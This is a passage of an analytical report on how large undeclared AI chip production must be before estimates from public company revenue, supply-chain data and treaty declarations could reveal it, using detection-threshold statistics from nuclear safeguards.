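# How much undeclared AI chip production could be detected from public data alone

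## What counts as undeclared chip production, and what outsiders can see

An AI chip is a data-centre accelerator, a processor for training and running AI models that combines one or more logic dies with stacks of fast memory in a single package. Leading AI systems need thousands of these chips, and only a handful of companies can make them, so researchers who design international agreements on AI often begin with the chips. Some of their proposals would require states or companies to declare every chip that leaves a factory. Undeclared production means AI chips that a producer makes but leaves out of its declaration. An outsider without inspectors or spies can still try to check a declaration by comparing it with an estimate of output based on public information. This report examines how much production would have to be missing before that comparison could show, with stated confidence, that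 the declaration is false.

Suppose a state declares one million AI chips for a year, and a research group abroad estimates 1.15 million. The extra 150,000 chips could be a secret stockpile or an error in the estimate. Errors of that size occur even with producers that nobody suspects of hiding anything. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported shipping 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, had modelled Nvidia's sales from revenue and prices and estimated 2.54 million, about 15 per cent lower. An overestimate of the same size would have looked like undeclared production. Whether a 15 per cent gap is suspicious depends on the estimate's error bar, the range in which its makers expect the true figure to lie.

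### The production chain

Production begins with a silicon wafer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, prints the circuits of most leading AI chips on wafers using its most advanced processes. Each wafer is then cut into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The yield is the share of dies that work.

Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies. Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packaging also has a yield below 100%, and the chips that pass the final test go to companies that build servers.

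The chips carry the names of designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and there may be another company between the designer and the manufacturer. Google, for example, buys its TPU chips from Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, whose best-known product is Huawei's Ascend series.

AI chips use a small share of output at some production stages and most of it at others. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four big American designers took only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, since phones, PCs and networking equipment use the same processes. They took roughly 80 to 85 per cent of CoWoS packaging capacity, even after the 2025 expansion, and nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025. A producer could therefore pass off the logic wafers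 for 150,000 extra AI chips as phone processors, but would find the memory and packaging much harder to explain.

### What one chip means in a declaration

A figure of one million chips is ambiguous unless an agreement defines what counts as a chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke of 6 million Blackwell processors, but he was counting dies. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so Epoch AI arrived at 3 million. An analyst who missed the distinction would have found a false discrepancy of 100 per cent. The natural unit to count is the finished package that passes its final test, since a die without memory cannot work as an AI chip.

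Timing differences also make it harder to compare public estimates with declarations. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so calculating a calendar-year figure requires assumptions about how its quarterly revenue was spread across the months. Published estimates also tend to count chips that customers have received, while a production declaration counts chips that a factory has finished. A packaged chip that sits in a warehouse over New Year therefore counts toward one year's production and the next year's shipments.

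An agreement also has to specify which government declares a chip, since an American company may design it and a Taiwanese company may manufacture it with Korean memory. Otherwise, two governments may count the chip and a third may not. Any of these mismatches can create a gap between a declaration and an estimate, even if the declaration is honest and the estimate is sound.

Chips also differ in computing power, and for most purposes the concern is how much computing an undeclared batch could do. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, converts other chips to H100e by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so the missing 150,000 chips would amount to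 150,000 H100e if they were H100s and about 345,000 H100e if they were TPUv7s.

Definitions of the unit vary. The draft treaty discussed below uses 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. The choice of bit width usually makes little difference, because halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's peak speed. But for a chip that departs from this pattern, a declaration in one unit and an estimate in the other would disagree even if both were accurate.

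Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Growth since then has been fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Under-reporting, diversion and hidden lines

A producer can keep chips out of a declaration in three ways, and they leave traces in different places.

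The simplest form of undeclared production is under-reporting at a declared line. For example, a publicly known factory makes 1.15 million chips, but the producer declares only one million. The extra chips use wafers, memory and packaging from the usual suppliers. If the producer sells them, they also bring in revenue, which an estimate based on company accounts may pick up. If a government takes them without an ordinary sale, the revenue may never appear in the accounts, but making the chips still uses the same materials.

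Diversion means that chips or parts leave a declared line without being recorded as output. Suppose a line makes 1.15 million logic dies, one per chip, and reports 150,000 of them (13 per cent) as scrap. If those dies actually work, someone can package them elsewhere, and the declared output of one million chips will still match the line's books. Outsiders who do not know the true yield to within a few percentage points cannot detect this from the logic dies alone. They would have to look at the memory supply, because the diverted dies still need HBM.

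A producer can also divert finished chips after declaring them. The production figure is then accurate, but the record of where the chips went is false. Strictly, this is not undeclared production, but it has the same result, a stock of unmonitored chips. No estimate of total output, however precise, would reveal it.

A hidden line is a separate factory, or part of one, that appears in no declaration. The known company's accounts can match the declared figure exactly while a hidden line runs elsewhere, so a gap of zero would be no evidence against one. The 15 per cent gap in the opening example would be weak evidence of one. A hidden line leaves traces through the buildings, power, materials and, above all, equipment it needs. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits.

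Real schemes could mix these methods. Diverted dies need a packaging line, for instance, and that line may itself be hidden.

### What the proposed agreements would require

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans and verify the halt mainly by tracking chips. Under Article VI, which covers production, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or might make AI chips, starting with fabrication and covering HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. The monitoring would follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Any plant that cannot be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's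 governing council could also cap annual output.

A separate article requires states to register every cluster of chips above 16 H100e, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and to update the register at least every 90 days. A gap of 150,000 H100e is equal to more than 9,000 clusters of the largest size that states don't have to register.

Article VI thus relies on watching the factories. An annual total alone, like the one in the opening example, would be a much weaker check. According to a companion post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the drafters work, inspectors could install video cameras, make spot checks, count components at successive stages to see that the numbers match, and counter the scrap trick by confirming that defective parts really go to disposal. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in the 1987 Intermediate-Range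 Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors stand at the gates of former missile plants, weigh the vehicles that came out and in some cases x-ray them. They concede that chips are harder to inspect because the outside of a chip reveals little about its function, though the large amount of HBM in current AI chips helps identify them.

The MIRI post guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring even under this regime, though it expects the regime to catch effectively all new production. The guess allows for chips that owners hide before the agreement starts and gaming processors that someone pools together, so it is not an estimate of undeclared production. It does suggest how much uncertainty advocates of strict monitoring would accept.

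Other work covers the same ground in less detail. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) describes a registry that would record a unique identifier and an owner for each AI chip, and supply-chain monitoring to find all the relevant factories. It treats supply-chain verification as important for many of the agreements it studies but leaves the design of that verification to others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, which can be small and may be hard to find. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) covers checks inside the fabrication plant, but to detect hardware tampering rather than to count the chips made there.

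No international duty to declare AI chip production appears to be in force as of December 2026, so any declaration tested against public data is hypothetical for now. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the passages from both governments in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention chip output. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist.

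### What public data includes

Public data here means company filings and statements, customs and trade statistics, figures published by analysts, press reports, commercial satellite images, and product teardowns, in which engineers take a device apart to see what it contains. It excludes inspections, confidential company records, and state intelligence such as spy satellite images. A leaked order book counts once a newspaper has printed its contents, although outsiders may be unable to check the figures.

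The boundary roughly follows Harack and colleagues' distinction between unilateral verification, which needs no help from the state under scrutiny, and cooperative verification, which does. Public data is the part of unilateral verification that anyone can perform. They conclude that unilateral methods alone are too weak for many AI agreements, chiefly because outsiders cannot see what computations a chip is running. They also note that every agreement on nuclear weapons before 1987 relied on unilateral verification. Chip production is easier to verify from outside than chip use, because factories, machines and memory stacks are physical things that somebody has to buy and ship.

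Public data can be cited without exposing an intelligence source. A government that learns of a violation from a spy or an intercepted message may keep quiet to protect the source, a problem Harack and colleagues call the disclosure dilemma. If the case is built from company filings and trade records instead, the accused state, its allies and independent experts can all check the calculations.

The weakness of this evidence is that much of it comes from the companies under scrutiny. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia start from Nvidia's reported revenue, and its estimates for Google's chips rely on what Broadcom tells investors. Analysts and journalists often depend on the same companies and their suppliers, so several published figures that agree may all come from one source. Trade statistics and satellite images come from other sources, but neither provides a count of chips. Customs categories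 can combine AI chips with other electronics, and a picture of a factory roof shows the size of the building but not what the machines inside are making.

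## Turning an error bar into a detection threshold

An honest declaration and a sound estimate can disagree, so an analyst needs to set a threshold in advance for how large a gap counts as evidence of cheating. The analyst also needs to know how large a violation must be to exceed that threshold reliably, which is about twice the threshold itself. Nuclear inspectors have used this arithmetic since the 1970s to look for missing plutonium, and most of it applies to chips.

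### The threshold formula

Call the estimate E and the declared output C. The residual, D, is the difference between them:

D = E − C

D is the number of chips the producer left out of its declaration, V, plus the estimation error. If the producer is honest, V is zero and D is only error. Assume for now that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The standard error, σ (sigma), measures the spread of the errors, about two thirds of which fall within one σ of zero.

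The analyst first chooses a false alarm rate, the chance of flagging a producer whose declaration is true. Only a positive residual, meaning an estimate above the declaration, suggests hidden chips. In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of errors lie more than 1.645σ above zero, so a 5 per cent false alarm rate requires an alarm level of 1.645σ. The multiplier, called a z-value, rises to 2.33 for a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and to 3.09 for 0.1 per cent.

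A violation exactly as large as the alarm level will escape half the time. The residual then clears the alarm only if the error happens to be positive, which is a coin toss. To catch a violation 95 per cent of the time, the test has to work even when the estimate comes out unluckily low. Only 5 per cent of errors lie more than 1.645σ below zero, so the violation has to exceed the alarm level by a further 1.645σ. In general:

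detection threshold = (z for false alarms + z for detection) × σ

The z-value for detection is 0 for a 50 per cent chance of catching the violation, 1.28 for 90 per cent and 1.645 for 95 per cent. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate and a 95 per cent chance of catching the violation, the threshold is 3.29σ.

Analysts usually publish a 90% interval instead of σ. This interval leaves 5% of the errors beyond each end, so it runs from 1.645σ below the estimate to 1.645σ above. Half its width is the alarm level for a 5% false alarm rate. The test detects a violation of that size half the time, and a violation equal to the full width, 3.29σ, 95% of the time. The analyst needs no further calculation and flags the producer if the declared figure lies below the bottom of the interval.

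The table applies the formula to a producer that declares one million chips. The error bars are hypothetical, and the thresholds are calculated from them, not taken from published results.

| 90% interval | σ | Alarm level (a violation this size escapes half the time) | Violation caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 30,400 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| ±15% | 91,200 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| ±30% | 182,400 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

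In the earlier example, a state declares one million chips and outsiders estimate 1.15 million. If the estimate has an error bar of ±5 per cent, the gap is nearly five σ, and fewer than one in a million honest producers would show a gap that large. At ±15 per cent, the gap is right at the alarm level. At ±30 per cent, it means very little, because about one honest producer in five would show a gap at least as large.

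The detection threshold depends heavily on what the "±" stands for. The 95 per cent threshold is 300,000 chips if ±15 per cent is a 90 per cent interval, but about 490,000 if it is one standard error. The choice of error rates matters less. With the 90 per cent interval, cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the threshold from 300,000 to 362,000, while keeping them at 5 per cent and accepting a 90 per cent detection probability lowers it to 267,000.

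### How nuclear inspectors use it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. In some of these plants the material is a liquid, a powder or scrap, so inspectors can't count items. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to recover plutonium, are the hardest case. Their operators keep a material balance. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in and subtract what went out to get the expected stock. They then measure the actual stock. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines the difference as material unaccounted for, or MUF. If the expected stock is 120 kg and the operator measures 112 kg, MUF is 8 kg.

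MUF corresponds to the residual D, except that it measures a shortage and D measures an excess. It is rarely zero in a plant of this kind because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Those errors combine into a standard error for the whole balance, σMUF. The glossary calls it "diversion into MUF" when someone removes material, lets it show up as unaccounted for, and counts on σMUF being large enough to explain the loss. A chip producer who under-reports by less than the error bar would be doing much the same.

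Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. These figures come from weapons physics and policy, not from what instruments can measure, and people dispute them. Cochran (2005) noted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted them cut by a factor of about eight. There is no agreed equivalent for AI chips.

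According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, inspectors should detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity within one month if the plutonium or highly enriched uranium is fresh, three months if it is in irradiated fuel, and one year if the material needs more processing, as low-enriched uranium does. The usual false alarm rate is 5 per cent or less (the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as an example), and inspectors plan for a detection probability of 90 per cent where they want it high and 20 per cent where they accept a low one. An advisory group proposed these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and Cochran stresses that it did not offer them as requirements.

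The nuclear safeguards literature uses almost the same threshold formula. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) sets the alarm at 1.65σ for a 5 per cent false alarm rate and shows that a loss of 3.3σ then triggers it 95 per cent of the time. To detect the loss of one significant quantity with the same reliability, a plant has to keep σ below that quantity divided by 3.3, which is about 2.4 kg for plutonium.

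Measurements at large plants can't reliably detect the diversion of one significant quantity. Bonner and colleagues describe a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year with a measurement error of 0.5 per cent of throughput. Its σ is half a significant quantity, so its 95 per cent threshold is 1.65 significant quantities. By the same formula, a diverter who took one significant quantity over the year would escape detection about 36 per cent of the time.

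Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is a much bigger problem. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990. Miller multiplied 3.29 by a measurement error of 1 per cent and by the amount of plutonium that Rokkasho was designed to process between annual stocktakes, and got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA once used this formula as a realistic standard of what accounting could achieve at a given plant, but later dropped it. Some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspected that it also hid how poor the results were. The 2022 glossary still gives 1 per cent as the expected error for a plutonium reprocessing plant.

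σ grows with throughput while the significant quantity stays fixed. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, trace this problem to the Barnwell plant in South Carolina. The plant was built by the late 1970s to process five tonnes of fuel a day, and its size already put the IAEA's detection goals in doubt. Chip production has the same problem. An interval of ±15 per cent gives a threshold of 300,000 chips for a producer that declares one million and 1.5 million chips for one that declares five million. If the amount of computing that worries other states stays the same while the industry grows, the test gets worse every year unless the estimates improve.

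Timeliness is also harder to match. The strictest nuclear goal is detection within one month, but listed companies generally report revenue quarterly, some weeks after the quarter ends.

### Errors that multiply

The normal distribution suits nuclear accounting because a material balance adds up many separate measurements, and the sum of many separate errors tends towards that distribution. Burr, Bonner and colleagues rely on this in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* when they describe alarm levels of two to three σ, which give false alarm rates of about 2.3 to 0.1 per cent.

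Chip estimates are mostly calculated by multiplying and dividing. An analyst divides revenue by price, or multiplies wafers by dies per wafer and by yield. Errors in these inputs also multiply, so the estimate's distribution is closer to log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The estimate is then as likely to be too high by a factor of 1.5 as too low by the same factor. If a factor of 1.5 covers 90 per cent of cases, an estimate of one million chips has an interval from 667,000 to 1.5 million, which extends 500,000 above the estimate but only 333,000 below it.

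The alarm rule still works. It flags a producer whose declaration lies below the bottom of the interval, which now means that the estimate is more than 1.5 times the declaration. For the test to catch a violation 95 per cent of the time, true output has to be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the declared figure, so a producer that declares one million chips would have to hide 1.25 million. The width rule no longer works, because it would put that hidden amount at 833,000, which is a third too low.

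Dividing the top of a skewed interval by the bottom gives the multiple of the declaration that true output must reach before the test detects the excess 95 per cent of the time. For tight estimates, this differs little from the symmetric rule. If the interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.05 to the estimate multiplied by 1.05, the threshold on a declaration of one million chips is 102,500 undeclared chips, against 100,000 under the symmetric rule. A factor of 1.15 gives 322,500 against 300,000. A factor of 1.30 gives 690,000 against 600,000, and the threshold climbs quickly at higher factors.

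### Noise and bias

Whether more data narrows an error bar depends on the kind of error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so highs and lows partly cancel over a long series. Bias, which the IAEA calls systematic error, stays the same each time, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

Ehinger and Johnson describe an example from a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany. The IAEA found that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so nobody was measuring the plutonium in undissolved specks of fuel. Taking more samples would not have corrected the omission. A chip analyst who assumes too low an average price for a producer's chips makes the same kind of error, and will overcount those chips every quarter until someone corrects the price. An analyst also makes this kind of error by counting dies when the agreement counts packages, or by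 using a fiscal year that doesn't match the declaration.

Suppose a producer makes 250,000 chips a quarter. Each quarterly estimate has a random standard error of 10 per cent, and there is also a constant bias of unknown size, with a standard error of 6 per cent. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and averaging over n quarters divides the random variance by n. The standard error of the total over n quarters, as a percentage of output, is therefore:

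σ = √(6² + 10²/n)

The next table gives the violation that a single test of the total would catch 95 per cent of the time, at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The inputs are again hypothetical.

| Period tested | Declared output | Threshold with random error only | Threshold with bias as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 250,000 | 82,000 (33%) | 96,000 (38%) |
| One year | 1 million | 165,000 (16%) | 257,000 (26%) |
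| Four years | 4 million | 329,000 (8%) | 855,000 (21%) |

With random error alone, four years of data reduce the threshold, as a share of output, to a quarter of its level after three months. With the bias included, the threshold never falls below about 20 per cent (3.29 × 6), however long the analyst waits. In numbers of chips, it keeps rising in both columns, so with the bias included, a producer that hides a steady 15 per cent accumulates 600,000 undeclared chips in four years while staying below the threshold.

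The same thing happens with plutonium. Between its start-up in 1977 and January 2003, Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant measured 206 kg less plutonium than should have arrived in spent fuel, a gap of nearly 3 per cent of everything processed. Random errors would largely have cancelled over that time. According to Lyman, Japan later attributed most of the gap to lasting causes: 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into another element and 12 kg had stayed in the fuel's metal cladding. That left 59 kg, or about seven significant quantities, and Lyman doubted that anyone could know the other three figures so precisely.

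An analyst can try to remove bias by comparing past estimates with figures known to be right and correcting for the average difference. The IAEA does this with measurement standards, and warns that some unknown bias remains. If a chip producer was already under-reporting the figures used for comparison, the correction would subtract the undeclared chips along with the bias. The correction could also go out of date when a new chip with a different price and yield takes over.

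Frequent tests catch a sudden diversion sooner but are worse at catching a slow one. Bonner and colleagues cite work from the 1980s which found that a single annual balance is more likely than twelve monthly ones to catch the steady diversion pattern that is hardest to detect. In the quarterly example, without the bias, an annual test has a 95 per cent chance of catching a producer that hides 165,000 chips evenly over the year. Four separate quarterly tests, with alarms set so that the false alarm rate for the whole year is still 5 per cent, have only a 73 per cent chance, because each one tests for a quarter of the violation against half of the annual σ. If the producer hides all 165,000 in one quarter, that quarter's test is almost certain to find them, up to nine months before the annual test.

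### What an alarm is worth

False alarms become likely when an analyst repeats a test that has a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Testing ten producers every quarter takes 40 tests a year. If all ten are honest and the errors are independent, the analyst should expect two false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 87 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires a false alarm rate of about 0.13 per cent for each test, or an alarm level of 3.02σ. This raises the 95 per cent detection threshold from 3.29σ to 4.66σ. For quarterly estimates good to ±15 per cent, the threshold rises from 30 per cent of declared output to about 43 per cent. Safeguards statisticians handle repeated tests in a similar way. Bonner and colleagues choose alarm levels so that the false alarm rate holds for a whole year of balances at a plant, not for each balance. Lasting bias makes the same honest producer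 trigger the alarm repeatedly, which can look like confirmation.

The chance that a flagged producer has cheated depends on how common cheating is, so a 5 per cent false alarm rate does not make a flagged producer 95 per cent likely to be guilty. Suppose that 2 per cent of annual declarations are false, and that each false one leaves out enough chips for the test to catch it 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 declarations, 20 are false and the test flags 19 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 980 true ones, which is 49. Only 19 of the 68 flagged producers, or 28 per cent, have cheated. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence from a test with how likely cheating was beforehand. If 10 per cent of declarations were false, 68 per cent of flagged producers would have cheated.

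The 2 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has the data to replace it. Nuclear history suggests that a low figure is reasonable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected all of them. But weaker systems repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities, so the known cases may understate how often states cheat. States would also disagree about the starting figure. A government that already distrusts a rival would choose one far above 2 per cent and could treat the same alarm as proof.

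An outsider who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a declaration is false therefore needs a much stricter test. If the prior probability of a false declaration is 2 per cent, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.1 per cent, which gives roughly one false alarm for every 19 correct ones. This raises the detection threshold to 4.74σ. With an interval of ±15 per cent, a producer that declares one million chips would have to hide about 432,000 more for the test to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting them, compared with 300,000 under the standard rule.

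The size of the residual matters as well as whether it crosses the threshold. In the opening example, with an interval of ±15 per cent, the gap of 150,000 is exactly halfway between zero and 300,000. If the producer is either honest or hiding 300,000 chips, the gap is equally likely in both cases and so is no evidence either way. The gap best fits a producer hiding 150,000 chips, and is 3.9 times as likely in that case as it is if the producer is honest. Even that would raise a 2 per cent prior probability that the producer is hiding chips to only about 7 per cent, which is enough to justify a closer look but far too little to justify an accusation.

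Lyman argued for the opposite trade-off. He wrote that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for catching smaller diversions, just as travellers put up with many needless airport searches after the attacks of September 2001. Under the formula, with an error of ±15 per cent, accepting a 20 per cent false alarm rate would lower the threshold for a million-chip producer from 300,000 to 227,000 chips. But an analyst with only public data can't settle a false alarm the way an airport guard can by quickly opening the bag, or request access to the plant as a nuclear inspector can.

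Even with access, settling an alarm can be slow. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder was sticking to the equipment. The operator's instrument for measuring that residue had an error of about 15 per cent, which was by itself more than a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million removing and cleaning the old equipment and installing new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. An analyst with only public data has no comparable way to check an alarm, so false alarms would accumulate unresolved. That is a strong reason to keep the false alarm rate low, or to use the alarm only as grounds for requesting an inspection.

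Statistics can show that two figures disagree by more than chance would explain, but not whether somebody lied, because a real discrepancy can also have an innocent cause. In March 2005, accounting staff at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain noticed that the figures for incoming material did not add up. A pipe had been leaking for months, and solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium had collected inside the plant.

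### Where σ comes from

All these thresholds depend on σ, which is where chips differ most from plutonium. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International puts the relative error of portable radiation instruments at 1 to 10 per cent and that of laboratory analysis at 0.1 to 1 per cent. People can check these figures because laboratories measure reference samples with known contents, and inspectors re-measure items that the operator has measured. The IAEA uses the differences between inspectors' and operators' measurements, collected over many inspections, to estimate how large each side's errors are.

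The error bar on a chip estimate is not based on such a history. An analyst gives each input, such as price or yield, a range based on how far off the assumed value might reasonably be, then combines the ranges into an interval. The interval reflects the analyst's judgement about what he or she doesn't know. That judgement can be good, but people often make their ranges too narrow, and they cannot allow for a mistake that nobody has thought of.

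Even instrument makers make this mistake. Safeguards statisticians speak of "dark uncertainty" when measurements vary more than the known sources of error predict. Burr and colleagues give the example of a method that measures uranium enrichment from gamma rays. Specialists estimated from the known sources of error that its random error was about 1 per cent or less, but inspectors found 2 to 4 per cent when they compared actual measurements of drums of uranium oxide.

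An error of that kind would make a test of chip declarations much less reliable. Suppose an analyst publishes an interval of ±15 per cent when the true σ is twice what the interval implies. The alarm threshold for a million-chip producer is still 150,000 chips, but the false alarm rate is now 21 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The chance of detecting 300,000 undeclared chips drops from 95 per cent to 79 per cent. If the prior probability of cheating is 2 per cent, the probability that a flagged producer has cheated falls from 28 per cent to about 7 per cent.

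When a company discloses a chip count, as Nvidia did for Blackwell, analysts can check whether their earlier interval contained it. Over time, nine in ten intervals should contain the disclosed figure. Such disclosures are rare, though, and a short record proves little. If an analyst's intervals were half as wide as they should be, each would contain the true figure about 59 per cent of the time, and the analyst would still have a 12 per cent chance of getting four out of four right.

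## Estimating output from company revenue, and the threshold it gives

Listed companies publish their revenue every quarter, and analysts can usually find out roughly what an AI chip sells for. Dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of the number of chips sold. Epoch AI uses this method for Nvidia, Google, AMD and the Chinese designer Cambricon, and publishes the range it assumes for most inputs, so anyone can calculate a detection threshold from its figures.

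### From Nvidia's accounts to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database starts with the revenue that Nvidia labels Compute, which covers AI chips and the equipment sold with them, but not networking. Compute revenue was $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. A little of that came from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99 per cent of it as hardware.

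The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give some figures when they present results to investors. They put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and at nearly 70 per cent of Compute revenue in the following quarter. Epoch AI has little information on the L40, a cheaper data-centre processor, so it sets L40 sales to zero and counts that revenue as H100 sales.

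Nvidia doesn't publish its chip prices either. For the B200, the first high-volume Blackwell chip, Epoch AI used Jensen Huang's remark that it would cost $30,000 to $40,000 and analysts' estimates for racks of 72 chips. The rack estimates work out at $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but they include networking equipment that Nvidia books elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that $35,000 to $40,000 was a reasonable range and widened it to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". If Nvidia earned $10 billion from B200s in a quarter, it sold about 238,000 of them at $42,000 each, or about 303,000 at $33,000.

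Finally, Epoch AI combines the errors using a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from the range for each input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 90% interval excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results. In a table generated in January 2026, Epoch AI estimates that 541,000 B300 chips, an upgraded version of Blackwell, were sold in the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000.

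The simulation can't correct a wrong price range. If the true average price was $31,000, nearly every run would use a price that was too high.

### Why Google's chips are harder to count

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so the analyst has to start from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, including networking chips. Its executives have said that custom AI processors make up about 65 per cent of that revenue, which implies about $13 billion from processors.

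Only part of that came from Google, and neither company discloses how much. For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom. Meta published that figure only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. For 2025, Epoch AI used the growth of Google's capital spending and other analysts' estimates to arrive at roughly $12 billion.

Epoch AI has to estimate the TPUv7's price by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the logic die, HBM, packaging, board and assembly. It estimates that the chip costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Broadcom's margin is 50 to 65 per cent of the selling price. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50 per cent margin and about $14,300 at 65 per cent, so the same revenue corresponds to 43 per cent more chips at the lower margin. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price run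 from $8,000 to $13,000, and Epoch AI's own median is $12,000.

The analyst also has to guess which TPUs Google bought. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the older v5e chips (74,000 H100e of computing power), 244,000 v6e chips (226,000 H100e) or 83,000 v7 chips (194,000 H100e). Confusing v6e with v7 therefore distorts the estimated number of chips far more than the computing power, while confusing v5e with v6e distorts the computing power more.

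Epoch AI's assumptions about this mix come largely from conversations with experts. In January 2026 it revised them, along with its assumptions about Broadcom's margins, after experts commented on its first version. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 per cent and their estimated computing power by 36 per cent. An analyst checking Google's declaration in H100e could therefore have cleared it before the revision and flagged it afterwards, without any new sales figures.

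Broadcom's accounts have since become harder to interpret. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Broadcom now supplies a custom chip to OpenAI and expects to start production shipments to Meta, so there are more customers to subtract. It also cites a Taiwanese press report that MediaTek, another chip designer, is reserving more wafer capacity for Google's TPUs. Any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek won't appear in Broadcom's revenue.

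### How the estimates fared against company figures

The table below compares company figures with outside estimates for the few chips that have both. The Nvidia rows run to October 2025 and exclude sales to China. Nvidia disclosed its figures in late 2025, so Epoch AI already knew them when it produced these estimates in January 2026.

| Chip | Outside estimate | Company figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
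| Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2, to end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2024 | 25,000–26,000 | about 25,000 (implied) | 0 to +4% |

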